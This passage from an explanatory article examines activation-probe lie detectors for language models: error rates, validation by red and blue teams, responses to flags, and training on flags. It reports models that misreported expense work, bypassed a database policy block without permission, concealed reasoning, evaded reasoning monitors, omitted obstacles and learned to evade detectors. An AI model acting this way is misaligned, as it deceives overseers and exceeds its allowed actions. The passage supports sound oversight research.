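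False positive rates can change too. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained probes on MASK or on simple true and false statements, then applied them to different conversations, in which the assistant either reports or contradicts facts from its instructions. They set each threshold to catch a chosen share of the lies, and the mismatch between the datasets could raise the false positive rate to levels they call impractical. If the rate in the example rose from 1 to 10 percent, 990 honest answers would be flagged and only 7 percent of flags would be correct.

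This also makes it risky to estimate how common lies are from the number of flags. With the assumed rates, 172 flags in 10,000 answers imply about 100 lies. But a detector with a false positive rate of 1.72 percent would raise as many flags if every answer were honest.

### What agreement adds

When the probe and the answer agree, developers can use the error rates of both to estimate how much more to trust the claim. Suppose the model's answers label 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false claims as true, while the probe labels 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false claims as true. A label of "true" then has a likelihood ratio of 4 from the answer and 9 from the probe. If their errors are independent, the combined ratio when both label a claim true is 4 × 9 = 36, so a claim that began at even odds is now about 97 percent likely to be true.

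Assuming that the two verdicts are independent probably overstates the evidence, because both come from the same model. Suppose instead that the probe errs only on claims where the model's answer is also wrong. Both verdicts are then "true" for 80 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones, a ratio of 8. This is slightly lower than the probe's ratio alone, so the model's answer adds no support for the claim.

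The leaking program is worse still. Expert reviewers have already approved it. If the probe and the answer both follow what a competent reviewer would conclude, both will call the program safe whether or not it leaks:

likelihood ratio = P(both say "safe" if it is safe) / P(both say "safe" if it leaks) = 1 / 1 = 1

If there was an 80 percent chance that the program was safe after the reviewers' work, the chance is still 80 percent after the probe and the model's answer agree.

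The developers don't know whether the probe and the model's answer both track the reviewers' judgment, but they can calculate how much that possibility weakens the evidence. Let s be the probability that both would indicate "safe" if the program leaked. The likelihood ratio of their agreement can't be more than 1/s. If s is 20 percent, the ratio is at most 5, which could raise the probability that the program is safe from 80 percent to about 95 percent. Reaching 99 percent would require an s of about 4 percent or less. Because of the validation gap, no test on claims that people can judge will measure s, and reading the same probe at more layers does little to lower it. A check that fails for other reasons, such as recording the program's network traffic, is more useful. It could miss a rare leak, but not because the reviewers had missed it.

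### A weak hope and a strong hope

How good a detector must be depends on what people want to claim with it. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two standards.

Under the *weak hope*, a lie detector is one of several auditing tools. A moderate signal is enough, because auditors follow it up with other evidence. The detector can even respond to something that accompanies lying, such as misbehaviour in general, instead of lying itself. The probes in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, meet this standard. They were built for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at a task. An auditor can use such a probe without establishing what the model believes about its own honesty.

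Under the *strong hope*, the detector supports confident claims about beliefs, such as "there is at least a 95 percent probability that this model does not believe it has goal G". A developer might base a safety argument on such a claim, so a mistake would matter much more. The claim also doesn't rule out that the model has G. Cooney and colleagues think someone could probably train a model to have bad goals that it isn't aware of enough to report, even if it were honest. A perfect lie detector would not flag that model, which is a good reason to look for bad goals directly as well.

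The reason to pursue the strong hope anyway is that the most dangerous models may have to be aware of their goals. A model that carries out a plan across many conversations without being caught presumably has to keep track of what it is trying to do. Evidence of what it believes about its goals could then reveal more than a few samples of its behaviour, in which one dangerous action may be a mistake that won't happen again. Cooney and colleagues' verdict on current detectors rules out only the strong hope for now, and they still consider the weak hope plausible.

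Suppose a model denies having a certain goal, and its developers put the chance that the denial is a lie at 20 percent (an invented figure). If their detector catches 73.2 percent of lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest answers, the absence of a flag lowers that chance to 6.3 percent, slightly above the 5 percent that a 95 percent standard allows. If it catches 5 percent of lies, the chance falls only to 19 percent. To meet the standard, the developers would need a detection rate of at least 79 percent, and they would need to know that it held for this kind of lie in this model.

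### What the strong claim would need

In an appendix, Cooney and colleagues sketch the argument a developer would have to make. It follows a format from safety engineering that breaks a claim down into smaller claims, evidence and assumptions. The evidence would come from a contest between two teams:

1. A red team builds a set of conversations with several models, some of which lie.
2. A blue team tries to identify the lies while keeping false alarms at an acceptable rate.
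3. The share of lies that the blue team misses gives an estimate of how often the detector would miss one.
4. Further assumptions connect that estimate to the real model, chiefly that its lies are no harder to catch than the red team's.

The red team has to verify its models' beliefs, which involves circularity, and a careless check can change those beliefs. Starting a model's reply with "The answer is" probably doesn't change its beliefs, but starting it with part of the answer might.

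The argument also fails if models behave differently in the contest. A capable model might recognize that researchers are testing a lie detector, tell lies that are easy to catch, and keep subtler ones for later. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this in lie detection. They think the problem may be easier to handle here than in other tests, because a red team can check whether a lie got past the detector and push its models to do as well as they can. It is unclear whether pushing the models this way would undermine the proof of what they believe.

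The remaining gap is that a red team may not be able to match the pressure of ordinary training. It has far less computing power and data than a company training a frontier model, and less freedom in how it trains. If the company's training favours lies that are hard to detect, it may do so more strongly than anything the red team can arrange, and the contest would then make detection look easier than it is. Letting the red team train directly against the detector might compensate, but nobody knows by how much, and Cooney and colleagues' tests included no such pressure.

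These gaps compound. If the argument rests on three independent assumptions and each is 90 percent likely to be right, there is only about a 73 percent chance that all three are right, even if the detector makes no errors. Cooney and colleagues don't think anyone can make the argument with high confidence today, and they leave open whether a fully satisfactory version is possible.

### Acting on a flag

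If fewer than half of the flags are right, the response to a flag should do little harm when the flag is wrong. Asking the question again neutrally in a new conversation takes very little effort and makes sense for every flag, though it won't expose a lie that the model repeats.

Expert review provides more information but can be expensive. In the talk *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Cundy says that going through one transcript of an AI coding agent in detail could cost thousands of dollars. Suppose each review costs $1,000. In the batch with 100 lies, reviewing the 172 flagged answers costs $172,000, or about $2,350 for each lie found. With 10 lies in the batch, each lie found costs nearly $15,000. Reviewing all 10,000 answers would cost $10 million, so the detector saves a great deal of money in either case. The experts should also read a random sample of unflagged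 answers, because any lies the detector missed will be among them. In the batch with 100 lies, only 27 of the more than 9,800 unflagged answers are lies, so a random sample of 100 would usually contain none.

Sometimes no expert can judge the answer. The system can then *abstain*, which means withholding the answer or passing it on marked as unverified. Let p be the probability that a flagged answer is a lie, L the cost of relying on a lie and H the cost of losing an honest answer. Withholding is the better choice when:

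L / H > (1 − p) / p

If the batch contains 100 lies, discarding the flagged answers is justified when relying on a lie is at least 1.4 times as harmful as losing an honest answer. With 10 lies, it has to be about 14 times as harmful. The flags are probably worth acting on in a system that approves changes to a hospital's software, but probably not in an assistant that recommends films.

A single flag is far too likely to be false to justify delaying a release. The same divergence would be a serious reason to wait if it appeared across many prompts, persisted when the questions were worded neutrally, and matched something the model did. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations in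 safety tests. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even to its own detriment. In these statements, neither company tied such a decision to readings of a model's activations.

### What the 2026 system cards report

AI companies publish a *system card* with a new model to describe how they tested it. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had experimented on Claude Opus 4.6 with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which are diagrams that trace how features contribute to an output. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on monitoring activations at scale in transcripts from the model's training.

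By July, Anthropic was running something close to this comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a Claude model that read transcripts alongside a Natural Language Autoencoder's descriptions of the activations. It looked for places where the descriptions conflicted with the stated reasoning of the model under study or contained more than that model had expressed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the result.

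In one example, Opus was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and note the overlap. At the same point, the descriptions included the phrase "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final report gave the doubled total without the note. Comparing the reasoning with the report is enough to confirm that the note is missing, but the possible motive in the descriptions is harder to confirm.

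In another case, a policy block stopped Opus from deleting rows in a company's live database, and it used a workaround without asking. The descriptions suggested that it believed the user had approved this, but the user hadn't. If the descriptions are right, the model was mistaken about its permission rather than knowingly defying anyone, and that calls for a different remedy than defiance would. The recurring theme closest to lying was that Opus sometimes internally represented facts as fabricated while it was inventing them.

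These findings don't show how often these problems occur. The investigator mostly read transcripts that other monitors had flagged. Those transcripts are more likely to contain real problems, which makes each new finding more credible, but they leave out lies the monitors didn't flag. The activations also came from an earlier version of the model than the one Anthropic released. Because the investigator, the autoencoder and the model under study all derive from Claude, they may share blind spots, which makes the human review more important.

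The same card has results from simpler comparisons. Opus 5 contradicted its own stated beliefs on MASK slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, but less often than the other models compared. The UK AI Security Institute had models continue transcripts in which they were already undermining safety research. It found discrepancies between reasoning and output in 1.6 percent of cases for Opus 5 and 15.6 percent for Claude Mythos 5.

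Comparisons that rely on written reasoning may be getting weaker. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a November commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An omission contains no false claim for a truth probe to check, so someone would have to ask the model about obstacles directly to get an answer to compare.

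So far, models' behaviour seems to have influenced the companies' overall verdicts more than internal readings have. Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low. On 1 September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised the rating to low, citing the incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low. This is how one would expect developers to use a tool that meets only the weak hope.

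### When flags reach the training data

Developers could train a model on the detector's verdicts to make it lie less. When Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, some models became honest, and others kept deceiving in ways the detector didn't catch. In later tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, larger models had less undetected deception, but still had some.

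The detector can have this effect without scoring the model directly. In both studies it only influenced how people's preferences were labelled, and the labels then shaped the model. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human labellers an alarm for suspected deception is equivalent. A company that sends flagged answers to experts and then trains on the experts' grades is therefore also training on its detector, perhaps without intending to.

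Cundy and Gleave cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the example, 99 percent of honest answers and 27 percent of lies raised no flag, a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, so the absence of a flag was evidence of honesty. If training leaves only the lies that the detector misses, no lies raise a flag, the ratio falls to about 1, and the absence of a flag is no longer evidence of honesty. Training that made the model honest would also reduce the number of flags, so developers can't tell from that reduction whether the model has become honest or has learned to evade the detector. They need a check that isn't used in training, such as expert grading of randomly chosen answers, with the grades kept out of training too. A second probe kept out of training is a weaker check, because it may rely on the same signals as the probe the model learned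 to evade.
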